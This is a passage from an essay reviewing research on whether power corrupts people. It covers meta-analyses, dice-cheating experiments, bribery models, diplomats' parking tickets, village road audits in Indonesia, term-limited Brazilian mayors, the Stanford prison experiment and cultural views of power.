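One difficulty for situated focus is that power also seems to make people less responsive to their surroundings. In five experiments, Galinsky, Liljenquist and colleagues (2008), in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, found that powerful people borrowed less from examples, conformed less to others' opinions and, when negotiating, relied more on their own outlook than on their opponent's reputation. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes a proposal by Jacob Hirsh and colleagues that would reconcile these findings with situated focus. They suggest that power weakens the competition between possible responses, so people act on the strongest one. When a situation strongly calls for some response, powerful people give it; otherwise they follow their own inclinations. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers say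 in advance which response is the strongest.

### What hundreds of studies add up to

Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 261 results from 154 papers on power and behaviour. They divided approach behaviour into a useful kind, such as speaking up and sharing knowledge, and a harmful kind, such as dishonesty, aggression and self-serving acts.

| Behaviour | Correlation with power |
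|---|---|
| All approach behaviour | 0.204 |
| Useful approach | 0.213 |
| Harmful approach | 0.192 |
| All inhibited behaviour | −0.141 |
| Silence, withdrawal, compliance and loafing | −0.237 |
| Helping and other prosocial behaviour | −0.074 |

The correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. Power accounts for less than 4% of the variation in harmful approach behaviour, and that category includes ordinary competition, which isn't corrupt. Power also correlated about as strongly with useful boldness as with the harmful kind.

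The figure for helping is odd because Wei and Jiao classed helping as a form of inhibition. Their analysis therefore counts a boss who gives generously on impulse as evidence against the theory, although Galinsky and colleagues would count her as evidence for it. In any case, the correlation for helping was close to zero and fell just short of statistical significance.

Wei and Jiao also compared felt power, a person's sense of having influence, with objective power, which they mostly measured as rank in an organisation. Felt power accounted for 89% of the variation in approach behaviour that the two explained together, and objective power for 11%. For inhibited behaviour, the shares were 66% and 34%. Once they controlled for felt power, objective power had no reliable direct effect on approach behaviour and was associated with more inhibition. Their suggested explanation is that some people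 hold power without noticing it. Another possibility is that high office brings scrutiny, which would make anyone careful. Only five papers had measured both objective power and inhibition, so the association may not be real.

These results don't show that real control hardly matters, because Wei and Jiao counted role-playing experiments as studies of felt power, along with studies that had people recall being powerful. A student manager who can really cut someone's pay has structural power, meaning actual control over what others get, but her results could still be counted as felt power. Questionnaires are also a problem, because when someone rates both her own influence and how often she speaks up, a high opinion of herself will raise both scores.

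Much of the evidence is also correlational. Guinote notes that assertive, talkative people tend to rise to power, so boldness may be a cause of power as well as an effect of it.

Wei and Jiao's tests for missing studies were also weak. One, the fail-safe number, estimates how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to cancel a result. It assumes that the missing studies average zero effect, but some may have found the opposite effect. They also checked whether the results were spread symmetrically around their average, but that is hard to interpret when studies differ as much as these did.

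Sabey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a later, larger analysis of 1,712 results from 269,534 participants. They found the theory well supported, with power more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition. Power affected behaviour largely through emotion, and less through attention and thought. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) presents this as a correction to psychologists' long-held assumption that power works by changing how people think.

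It is still uncertain whether power changes thinking by making people feel good. *Felt power explains the link between position power and experienced emotions* (2017) calls earlier findings on power and mood inconsistent, and Guinote points out that anger drives people towards a target without being pleasant. Cheerful people may also be more inclined to feel powerful. A good test would follow people who got a promotion and hated it. If good feelings cause most of the change, those people should change less than colleagues who got the same powers and enjoyed them.

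## The view that power reveals character and attracts the wrong people

Most managers applied for their promotions, which is partly why few of them hate being promoted. Anyone who studies managers is therefore mostly studying people who wanted to manage. Sturm and Antonakis note that Plato thought power easily corrupts people who seek it for its own sake.

People who hold this view today usually make two claims. The first is that power frees people to act on the character they already have. Becoming a head teacher, for example, lets someone who always wanted to help poorer pupils pay for their school trips, but it also lets someone who always enjoyed humiliating people do it in assembly. As Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* puts it, "If you're a mensch, you'll get nicer." The second claim is that positions of power tend to go to the people who most want them, and that these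 people tend to be worse than average.

Either claim could be true without the other, and they predict different things. Suppose we knew how domineering everyone was before anyone got power. If power reveals character, domineering and mild people should behave fairly similarly without power and differ much more once they have it. If power only attracts the wrong people, they should differ as much in office as out of it, but domineering people should be more likely to hold office.

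To test whether power reveals character, researchers have to measure character before people gain power. Otherwise, whenever a kind man turns cruel in office, we can say he was cruel all along, and nothing could count against the idea.

### Does power widen the differences between people?

In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) compared communally oriented people, who help a friend because the friend needs it, with exchange-oriented people, who keep track of favours and expect a fair return. In three studies, the researchers got participants thinking about power without telling them, first with words related to power and then with ordinary surroundings, such as a professor's chair. The communally oriented people responded more responsibly and the exchange-oriented people more selfishly.

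DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found something similar for moral identity, which is how much being moral matters to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

We'd expect these results if power reveals character, and they are hard to explain if power makes everyone greedier. But they concern the feeling of power, and a student who sits in a professor's chair gains no actual power over anyone's grades. Each paper found its pattern more than once, which is somewhat reassuring given the disputes over replication, but a repeat by the same researchers is a weaker test than a repeat by sceptics.

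Character may also be less fixed than this view assumes. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019) gave leaders real money to divide and varied how many followers they had, much as Bendahan and colleagues did in Switzerland. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. If a person's principles weaken when she gets a larger team, then power changes some of the character it is supposed to reveal.

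### Leaders who fear losing their place

Some people want rank to tell others what to do, and some want it to be admired. Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments on how these motives affect leaders. They measured dominance motivation with statements such as "I would enjoy having authority over people", and prestige motivation with statements about wanting to be admired or asked for advice.

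In an experiment described in *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), leaders directed a group's work, evaluated the other members and decided how to divide the rewards. The researchers told some leaders that their position was secure and others that roles might change during the session. In a third version, everyone had equal authority. The experimenter then mentioned, as if in passing, that one member of the group was especially good at the task.

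A leader who wanted the group to do well would have put the expert to work. Leaders with high dominance motivation and an insecure position did the opposite:

- In a puzzle-building task, they gave the expert a stopwatch and let less competent people do the building.
- When they had to choose someone to leave the group, they chose the expert over a member whom the experimenter had described as fairly inept.
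- When they alone had clues that would help the group, they kept most of the best ones to themselves.

Leaders with the same motive but a secure position didn't do these things. Leaders high in prestige motivation put the group first even when they might lose their position. Most leaders in the five experiments served their groups.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that power corrupts by removing threats. According to approach-inhibition theory, power should have less effect on people who could easily lose it, but here the threat of losing power brought out the bad behaviour. Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may be more corrupting than absolute power. The experiments don't establish that, because a secure leader had nothing to gain by sidelining the expert. To find out whether secure leaders behave well, researchers would have to tempt them with something that security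 doesn't already give them, such as a larger share of the group's pay.

The same laboratory has found the pattern several more times. In three experiments reported in *On keeping your enemies close*, Mead and Maner (2012) found that insecure leaders with high dominance motivation tried to stay physically close to a talented subordinate. In one experiment, they placed their chair about 5 inches from the subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches when the two were equals. The effect appeared only when the group had no rival group. In four further experiments, which Maner and Case also describe, such leaders kept the talented member from talking to or befriending the others. The finding has held up across different tasks, but a replication by an independent laboratory using its own tasks would be a stronger test.

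It's also hard to sort real leaders into the two types. People who want authority tend to want admiration too, and the correlation between the two motives ranged from about 0.30 to 0.65 in these researchers' studies. The analyses estimate the effect of each motive with the other held constant. A politician with strong motives of both kinds would feel pulled in both directions.

### Dominant people cheat with or without power

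If bad leaders were already bad before they got power, a questionnaire might identify them in advance. Kim and Guinote tested this in five studies, reported in *Cheating at the Top* (2021). They measured dominance with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way", and also asked people how much others respected them.

In the first study, 204 students each threw a die twice in private, reported the total, and got that many raffle tickets. The researchers couldn't tell whether a student who reported 12 had lied, since about one honest student in 36 will throw a double six. But luck doesn't depend on personality, so if everyone had told the truth, dominant and mild students would have reported about the same totals. Dominant students reported higher ones, with a correlation of 0.255, which is too large to attribute to chance. Since luck causes much of the variation in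 the totals, the link between dominance and lying is probably stronger than that figure suggests.

| Participants | Opportunity for dishonesty | More dominant people | People with more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | Reporting private die throws | More dishonest | Not studied |
| 179 employees | Reporting throws of a computerised die | More dishonest | More dishonest, but not reliably so after allowing for dominance |
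| 141 students playing managers and assistants | Excusing misconduct on a questionnaire | Excused more | Excused less |
| 178 working adults recalling power or the lack of it | Claiming to have solved impossible puzzles | More dishonest, but not reliably so after allowing for their wish to do well | No reliable difference |
| 664 members of local Facebook groups | Breaking Covid-19 lockdown rules | Broke more | Broke more, but not reliably so after allowing for dominance |

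The second study could detect individual lies because the computer's throws always added up to 12. Employees needed 14 to qualify for some better-paid work, and 63 of the 179 claimed to have reached it.

In the third and fourth studies, Kim and Guinote measured dominance at least a week before assigning power at random, so power can't have caused the dominance. If power reveals character, it should have widened the gap in dishonesty between dominant and mild people, but it didn't. Dominant people were about as dishonest without power as with it. Studies with fewer than 200 people could easily miss a modest increase in the gap, but these results fit the claim that power attracts the wrong people better than the claim that it reveals them.

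Kim and Guinote suggest that powerful people may be more dishonest mainly because dominant people get the powerful jobs, but in their data dominance and prestige account for only a small part of the association between power and dishonesty. Among the employees, adjusting for these two traits lowered the estimated effect of power on dishonesty from 0.360 to 0.299, or by about 17%. In the lockdown study, it lowered the estimate from 0.121 to 0.103, or by about 15%. Neither estimate was statistically significant after the adjustment, but both had been only just significant before it.

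Even those percentages may be too high. Once someone becomes a supervisor, others may let her have her way because of her position, so she might agree that they do. In that case, some of the apparent tendency of dominant people to get powerful jobs would come from the jobs making people sound more dominant.

A bigger problem is that none of these studies gave powerful people a chance to profit from their power. The student managers decided how much their assistants would receive in vouchers, but the questionnaire asked about taking shortcuts in general. The Swiss leaders, by contrast, could take money directly from their followers, and those with more power took it more often. Someone given power might stay as honest about puzzles as before but become much more willing to take her team's money. Kim and Guinote have good evidence that dominant people cheat more, but their experiments don't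 test whether power corrupts people.

### Who wants to work for the government?

Dishonest people could also end up in office because they like what it offers. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) used a dice task to test whether students in India who cheat are more likely to want government jobs.

More throws make this kind of test more informative. Over 40 throws, an honest student should total about 140 and has only about a 1% chance of exceeding 165. The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds* reports that more than a third of the students in India had totals in the top 1% of the range expected from honest reports. Nearly all of those students must have exaggerated, even though no single throw was provably false. The test can't distinguish students who exaggerated only a little from honest students who were lucky.

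Hanna and Wang found that students who cheated on a task were more likely to prefer government jobs, and students who behaved more generously were less likely to. The effect of cheating was small. The College Fix puts it at 6.3%, so if 50 out of 100 honest students wanted to work for the government, about 53 out of 100 students who cheated would. Cheating on the task does seem to be linked to behaviour outside the laboratory, because civil servants who cheated on it were more likely to behave corruptly at work. Students' stated attitudes to corruption didn't reliably predict which jobs they wanted. Hanna and Wang also calculated that picking the most able applicants wouldn't make the average recruit any more honest.

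Barfort and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark, which has very little corruption. The more honest students there wanted to work in public service, while the dishonest students cared more about money and preferred private companies, which paid better.

The two results make sense together if dishonest students are looking for money in both countries. A student who wants to get rich may apply to be an official where officials can take bribes, and to a bank where they can't. Institutions would then affect what kind of people reach office as well as how they behave in it. A government that tolerates bribery would keep attracting people who want it to continue. If it started to punish bribery, some of the benefit would come only years later, as fewer dishonest people applied.

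Two countries are limited evidence for that conclusion, and they also differ in how good and how secure government jobs are. Students' preferences also don't show who ends up in government, since many who want a government post won't get one. A better test would compare applicants in one country before and after a crackdown on bribery.

Employers also influence who gains power. Kim and Guinote cite research on the British civil service in which managers were more dominant than the general public, and senior managers even more so. They warn employers not to mistake dominant people's confidence for competence.

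### What the selection of bad characters can explain

The dice studies tell us little about a status drive, because a student who hopes to take bribes may not care about rank. The evidence on dominance is more relevant. Yudkowsky's reformer sincerely wants to help until he gets power, but dominant people say they like being in charge before they have any power, and they cheat even when they have none to abuse. A status drive that power neither created nor awakened could therefore cause a good deal of misconduct among the powerful.

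The status drive would have to be of a particular kind, though. Maner and Mead's prestige-motivated leaders also wanted high rank, and they helped their groups. The desire for rank seems to do harm mainly when it is a desire to command others. A questionnaire also doesn't show whether that desire is evolved or learned.

Filling offices by lottery would stop dominant people from being overrepresented. But Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random, and most of those with more power still fell short of their own stated standards. Someone who thinks power only reveals character could reply that these people had been selfish all along. If most people are like that, choosing better people for office won't help much.

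## The view that power without accountability is enough

Many economists would start from the fact that none of the Swiss leaders had to answer to the followers whose money they took. On their view, officials are ordinary people who want more money and less trouble, so an official who controls something other people need and is unlikely to get caught will tend to abuse his position, whether or not he enjoys being in charge.

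This view would explain why power corrupts people even though greed is common everywhere. Most citizens never get a chance to sell a building permit, but the clerk who issues permits gets that chance every week. His position also protects him, because a builder who reports him may need another permit next month. The clerk's character hasn't changed, and he needn't have wanted the job for bad reasons. If his manager starts checking his files, he will probably become honest again.

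### When a bribe is worth taking

The economist Gary Becker modelled crime in 1968 as a choice that depends on the likely punishment. Applied to an official who can take a bribe, the simplest version says that he gains on average if

*B* > *p* × *F*

where *B* is the bribe, *p* is the chance that someone catches and punishes him, and *F* is what the punishment would cost him.

Suppose a builder offers an inspector $1,000 to overlook bad wiring, and the inspector would lose a job worth $30,000 to him if punished. If the chance of punishment is 2%, the expected cost is $600, so the bribe is worth taking. At 5%, the expected cost is $1,500, so he should refuse. The break-even point is about 3.3%. The city could also deter him by keeping the chance at 2% and raising the penalty above $50,000.

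The chance of being punished is usually much lower than the chance of being audited. Suppose the city audits every inspector, but auditors notice half of all bribes and the city punishes one in fifty of those they notice. Then *p* is 1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, and our inspector takes the bribe even though he knows he will be audited.

Many people also dislike taking bribes even when it's safe. We can add that dislike to the model as a dollar amount, *M*, so that the official takes the bribe if *B* > *pF* + *M*. An inspector who would feel $500 worth of guilt refuses the $1,000 at a 2% risk, because *pF* + *M* is $1,100. If the risk falls to zero, he accepts. The strongest version of the accountability view is that *M* is small for nearly everyone. To test it, we would remove all sanctions from a large group of officials and see how many behave well anyway.

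### Diplomats who didn't have to pay parking fines

New York ran something close to that test by accident. Until late 2002, police could ticket a United Nations diplomat's car, but the city couldn't make the diplomat pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied the unpaid tickets of diplomats from 149 countries. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets and owed more than $18 million in fines.

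In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%.

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

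It's hard to see how a drive for rank would help explain that drop. In 43% of cases the diplomat had parked in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking someone's driveway or the entrance to a business. People do that because they're in a hurry and the space is there, and the diplomats stopped when they could lose their plates for it.

The figures from before the crackdown fit the accountability view less well. With no enforcement, everyone who found parking a nuisance should have collected tickets, but 22 of the 149 missions averaged 0.0 unpaid tickets per diplomat. Some of these cases have ordinary explanations. Each mission had two legal spaces, which may be enough for a very small one, and diplomats from Oman and Turkey got plenty of tickets but paid them. But two spaces were probably not enough for Japan's 47 diplomats or Canada's 24, and both missions were among the 22.

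Fisman and Miguel found little evidence that these diplomats feared trouble at home. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their stay didn't leave New York any sooner, and a search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories on the subject, mostly about the general problem. Many diplomats therefore seem to have behaved well without facing any sanction, and *M* can't be small for all of them.

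Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to leave more tickets unpaid. For missions of equal size, going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel attribute this to norms that diplomats brought with them. However, the raw correlation between home corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, and Kuwait, which had the most unpaid tickets per diplomat, was rated less corrupt than average. The proportional link with home corruption was about the same after the crackdown, though the estimate is imprecise. Enforcement seems to have cut violations by a similar proportion for diplomats from clean and corrupt countries, so those from corrupt countries still tended to commit more.

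The diplomats also committed more parking violations the longer they stayed. Fisman and Miguel put the rise at 8.4% a month, but their regression table lists time in logarithms, which would mean a rise of only about 6% for each doubling of a diplomat's stay. Violations rose fastest, proportionally, among diplomats from less corrupt countries, who started from very low rates, and this rise happened almost entirely before the crackdown. This suggests that decent people slowly learned what they could get away with, but part of the pattern may come from differences between those who stayed and those who left, because the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself.

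One reason for caution is that the study tests only what happens when people can safely ignore a rule. A new mayor experiences that too, but also gains power over other people, which immunity from parking fines doesn't provide.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested accountability on officials who controlled real budgets. His experiment covered 608 villages in Java, each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that central government auditors would definitely come. In the rest, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

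To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers about their pay. Olken counted the difference between what the road should have cost and what the village claimed to have spent as missing money. Since some material is lost even when builders are honest, the team built four short roads of its own to measure the normal loss.

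In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the spending on the main road items was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this to 19.2%. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction were close to eight percentage points, but one that compared only similar districts was 4.8 points and not statistically significant. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the missing spending.

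Still, a 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit removed less than a third of the missing money. The bribery condition may explain this. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but mostly things like absent receipts, which make an official look bad without proving that he stole. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the auditors' agency itself had a poor reputation, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Even officials who were certain to be audited therefore had a fairly small chance of being punished. Olken estimated that audits reduced the missing share to about 6% in villages where the head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a public scandal.

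Some officials may have found another way to profit. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; the average household's chance was 30%. Olken suspects favouritism, though he acknowledges that relatives may have been more reliable workers.

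He also tried to make officials answer to their neighbours by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. This raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on the total amount missing. It did reduce the theft of wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, whereas no particular person lost money when the gravel was thin. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, later reanalysed the data and found that the villagers' efforts worked well where no audit was coming but made no difference in villages due to be audited. They think people put less effort into watching officials when the government is already doing it.

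### Brazilian mayors who can't run again

Elections also hold officials to account, and a mayor who can't run again has less to fear from voters. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, compared first-term and second-term mayors in 476 Brazilian municipalities, where mayors could serve only two terms in a row. The government had chosen the towns for audit by lottery, so neither group could avoid the auditors.

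Auditors linked 5.5% of the audited money to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan estimate that corruption was 27% lower under first-term mayors. If anything, we might have expected less corruption under second-term mayors, because voters had already had a chance to vote out the corrupt ones.

Towns that re-elect their mayors may be more tolerant of corruption. To check this, Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won with towns where he had narrowly lost. They estimated a gap in corruption of 2.8 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but with the most flexible model they couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

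The gap might also exist because second-term mayors have had four more years to learn how to steal. But it remained when Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who had held local office before. It also remained when they used only first-term mayors who later won re-election, to try to compare equally able politicians. The second check is limited because some of those mayors may have won re-election by stealing less.

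The best evidence for accountability is that the gap between first- and second-term mayors appeared mainly in towns without local media, where it was about nine percentage points. There was little gap in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, presumably because a second-term mayor who stole could still get into trouble. First- and second-term mayors also didn't differ in the kinds of mismanagement that voters rarely notice. If second-term mayors had merely become more skilled at corruption, they should have committed more of this mismanagement too.

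The total amount of corruption is less certain. *Do government audits reduce corruption*, a later study of the same audit programme, found that 30% of audited funds were diverted, several times the share that Ferraz and Finan reported. Such a large difference probably arose because the two teams counted different things as corruption. Comparisons between mayors are more trustworthy than either total when the same team judged them by the same rules.

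### The Stanford prison experiment

The most famous evidence that a situation can corrupt ordinary people is much weaker than any of these studies. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners. The guards became abusive. According to the University of Exeter, the researchers concluded that it is "natural" for people in authority to behave oppressively.

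Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi published the first major critique of the experiment's method in 1975, according to The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment*. The most damaging evidence came later from the experiment's own archive, which Le Texier (2019) combined with interviews with 15 participants in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*. Perry (2025) explains in *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* that Le Texier's research showed the experimenters had coached the guards to dehumanise the prisoners.

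David Jaffe, who played the prison's warden, was taped talking to John Mark, a guard who didn't want to be harsh. Jaffe told him that "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard,'" as quoted in Prison Legal News. A demand effect is a change in behaviour that occurs when participants guess what the experimenter expects, and this guard was told directly. Macmillan Learning points out that the guards thought of themselves as the experimenters' assistants. Their cruelty therefore doesn't show what power does to people left to themselves, though it may show that people will do unpleasant things to help a scientist.

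In a study run with the BBC, Reicher and Haslam also divided men at random into guards and prisoners, this time for eight days (*Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, 2006). The guards never came to see themselves as a group and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overcame them. Reicher argues that tyranny takes hold when groups break down and can't use power effectively, according to the University of St Andrews' *The psychology of tyranny*.

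In *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Zimbardo (2006) dismissed the BBC study as the product of a television company's interests. His objection to the television has some merit, because the guards knew that the BBC was filming them and had good reason not to let their neighbours see them bullying prisoners. Their restraint could be an effect of accountability. The study shows that giving people the role of guard isn't enough to make them abusive, but it can't show how they would have behaved with nobody watching.

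The accountability view is only slightly weaker without the Stanford experiment. Even if Zimbardo's guards had been cruel without prompting, that would have been better evidence that people enjoy dominating others than that ordinary self-interest leads to abuse, because guards don't get richer by humiliating prisoners.

### What does accountability suppress?

Someone who believes in an evolved status drive can accept nearly all the field evidence. Suppose bullying in a classroom stops whenever the teacher walks in. She knows that her pupils bully one another when she isn't looking, but not whether they do it for lunch money or because they enjoy it.

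The same problem affects the bribery condition. Let *S* be the pleasure an official takes in having someone at his mercy, again measured in money. He then abuses his position if *B* + *S* > *pF* + *M*. The inspector who refused $1,000 because his total cost was $1,100 would accept it if making the builder beg was worth another $200 to him. Raising the chance of punishment reduces abuse whether *S* is zero or large, so we can't tell which it is from a fall in abuse after a crackdown.

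Defenders of the accountability view can answer that *S* is unnecessary, because it is enough that the diplomats wanted parking and the mayors wanted money. This is a good answer for the abuses that these researchers measured, but those were abuses that leave records. An engineer can dig a hole and find that the gravel is missing, whereas nobody records when an official makes villagers wait all morning because he likes to see them wait. If a status drive shows up mostly in that sort of petty cruelty, studies of stolen money would not detect it.

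A liking for office might even make accountability work better. Ferraz and Finan's model includes what they call ego-rents, the satisfaction a politician gets from holding office. In the model, a corrupt first-term mayor resists a chance to steal if the amount is no more than

δ × (μ + *E*)

where μ is what he expects to steal in a second term, *E* is the ego-rent and δ is a discount for having to wait. If μ is $100,000, δ is 0.9 and he doesn't care about office for its own sake, he resists thefts of up to $90,000. If being mayor is worth another $50,000 to him, he resists thefts of up to $135,000, because he has more to lose.

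The effect depends on what a mayor enjoys. One who loves being mayor has an extra reason to behave until his last term, but one who enjoys pushing people around is rewarded by the abuse itself, so stopping him would take a larger or more certain punishment.

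## The view that cultures teach people what power is for

Some cultures teach children that whoever gets to the top has earned a reward, while others teach that he has taken on a duty to everyone below him. What a mayor enjoys about office may depend on which of these she learned growing up. People who hold the cultural view think that power mainly corrupts those who learned to see it as a reward.

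Suppose two brothers inherit fishing boats in different villages, and each decides who crews the best one. The first crews it himself and keeps the best catch, because that's what he thinks owning boats is for. The second gives the place to a neighbour with debts and would be ashamed to do anything else. In terms of the bribery condition, the second brother has a larger *M*, or dislike of abusing his position, and on the cultural view he learned it from his village.

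### Power for oneself and power for others

Psychologists call people individualists if they see themselves as independent, and collectivists if they see themselves mainly as part of a group. Either outlook can be vertical, which means accepting differences in rank, or horizontal, which means favouring equality. Vertical individualists, for instance, want to compete and stand out, while horizontal collectivists care about shared goals but don't want to submit to authority. Researchers usually measure these orientations by asking people how much they agree with statements on topics such as the importance of winning or the wellbeing of colleagues.

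*Culture and Concepts of Power* (Torelli and Shavitt, 2010) reports five studies in which vertical individualists tended to see power as a way to advance their own status and prestige, while horizontal collectivists tended to see it as a way to help others. A follow-up, *The impact of power on information processing depends on cultural orientation*, links these views to different ways of thinking about people. For example, a manager who wants to outrank her staff can rely on stereotypes, but one who wants to help them has to find out what each person needs.

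Using a reaction-time task, Zhong and colleagues found that Westerners linked "power" more strongly with words such as "deserve", while people from Eastern cultures linked it more strongly with words such as "duty" (described in Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues, 2022, *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility*).

The two ideas of power aren't opposites, though. In an unpublished study of about 145 German students, Scholl and colleagues found that those with more individualist values saw more opportunity in a powerful role (a correlation of 0.31) but no less responsibility. Students with more collectivist values saw more of both (0.28 for responsibility and 0.24 for opportunity). Values only weakly predicted how students saw power, since none of these correlations accounts for more than 10% of the variation between them.

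A culture can also accept steep hierarchies without accepting abuse. Geert Hofstede used a survey of more than 100,000 IBM employees to develop a measure called power distance, which is how far people expect and accept differences in rank. East Asian cultures score fairly high on it and most Western ones fairly low, according to *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank*. If Zhong and colleagues are right, some of the cultures that accept rank most readily also expect the most from those who have it. Leaders may not meet that expectation, though. Subordinates in cultures with high power distance tend to be afraid to disagree with their superiors, so they are unlikely to speak up when a leader neglects her duties.

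### Describing the same job in two ways

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a culture, but they can randomly assign them to hear different descriptions of the same job. In many experiments, Sassenberg, Scholl and colleagues have described power either as an opportunity to make things happen or as a responsibility to take care of things.

People can see power as an opportunity without being greedy. A health minister, for example, may see her office as an opportunity to get rid of malaria. Scholl and colleagues insist that how someone views her power is separate from what she wants to do with it, so their distinction overlaps only partly with Torelli and Shavitt's.

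In four experiments by Sassenberg and colleagues (2012), participants imagined sitting on a committee organising a sports event and judged 12 measures, such as extensive security checks. Some judged how much each measure would contribute to the event's success, and others judged whether it was ethically responsible. Both groups thought the position equally powerful, but those who had judged responsibility found power less attractive, especially if they tended to strive for self-fulfilment.

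Responsibility also seems to be stressful. In another experiment, participants recalled having either power or little power, then gave a speech to a webcam. Those who had recalled power as a responsibility felt powerful, but their hearts and blood vessels responded much like those of people who had recalled having little power.

These results matter for who ends up in office. If a culture presents office as a burden, people who want it for their own fulfilment may not pursue it, which would reduce the problem of the wrong people seeking power. But presenting office this way would presumably also deter some capable and decent people.

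In *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity* (2017), De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues studied whether leaders listen to advice. They surveyed leaders and asked subordinates how well those leaders took advice. Among leaders who felt powerful, those who saw their power as an opportunity were rated as taking less advice. In an experiment with leaders from Chile and the Netherlands, participants estimated things like the cost of an expensive holiday, saw an expert's estimate, and then could revise their own. Leaders who had just written about a time when they felt responsible for people below them moved further towards the expert's estimate than those who had written about opportunities. A laboratory experiment with team captains gave the same result, apparently because captains who thought about responsibility valued the advice more.

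However, even a greedy captain had good reason to take advice in the laboratory experiment, because the adviser was always right and the best team won a bonus. The studies suggest that a sense of responsibility makes people with power more careful, but not necessarily less selfish.

Experiments in which participants divide tokens come closer to testing selfishness. Scholl and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Scheepers and colleagues in which people who saw their power as an opportunity kept more for themselves than those who saw it as a responsibility. De Cremer and van Dijk found in 2008 that leaders appointed by the experimenter took more than followers did, but leaders who believed the followers had elected them did not. When the researchers emphasised responsibility, appointed leaders shared as much as elected ones.

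### Why give more to someone who is powerless?

The most puzzling result in this area comes from bargaining experiments. In the ultimatum game, an allocator proposes how to split some money, and a recipient can accept or refuse. If the recipient refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse.

A version called the delta game covers the ground between them. Suppose the allocator has 100 tokens and offers *x*. If the recipient refuses, both players' shares are multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, so refusing costs the allocator

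(1 − δ) × (100 − *x*)

With an offer of 20 tokens, the costs of a refusal are:

| δ | Cost to the allocator | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ultimatum game) | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 (same as a dictator game) | 0 | 0 |

An allocator who cares only about tokens should offer less as δ rises, because a refusal hurts him less. He should offer the least when δ is 1, because the recipient then can't hurt him at all.

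In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) used a modified ultimatum game to shift power between the players. Allocators offered less as the recipient's power shrank, but their offers rose again when the recipient had none. Handgraaf and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in how allocators framed the situation. Allocators still have to bargain with a recipient who has a little power, but they may feel responsible for one who depends on them entirely.

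So more power doesn't always mean more abuse. The result is also hard to explain on the accountability view, at least if each person's *M* is fixed. Removing the last of the recipient's power removes the last threat to the allocator, which should make him meaner. Instead, *M* seems to have gone up. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, a very weak safeguard could be worse than none. A care home manager who is kind to residents because they rely on her might become less kind once they can file complaints that cost her £10 each, since she may start to treat them as opponents.

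Recipients in bargaining games still do better with a real threat than when they rely on kindness. Offers in ultimatum games are usually close to half, while people in dictator games typically give away 20 to 30%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people are safest when they are helpless. Slave owners also had almost complete power over the people they enslaved, and it didn't make them generous. A defender of the cultural view could answer that slave-owning societies taught owners they were entitled to use people, so the helplessness of enslaved people never made owners feel responsible for them. That's plausible, but the bargaining experiments can't confirm it.

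### Does a sense of responsibility survive temptation?

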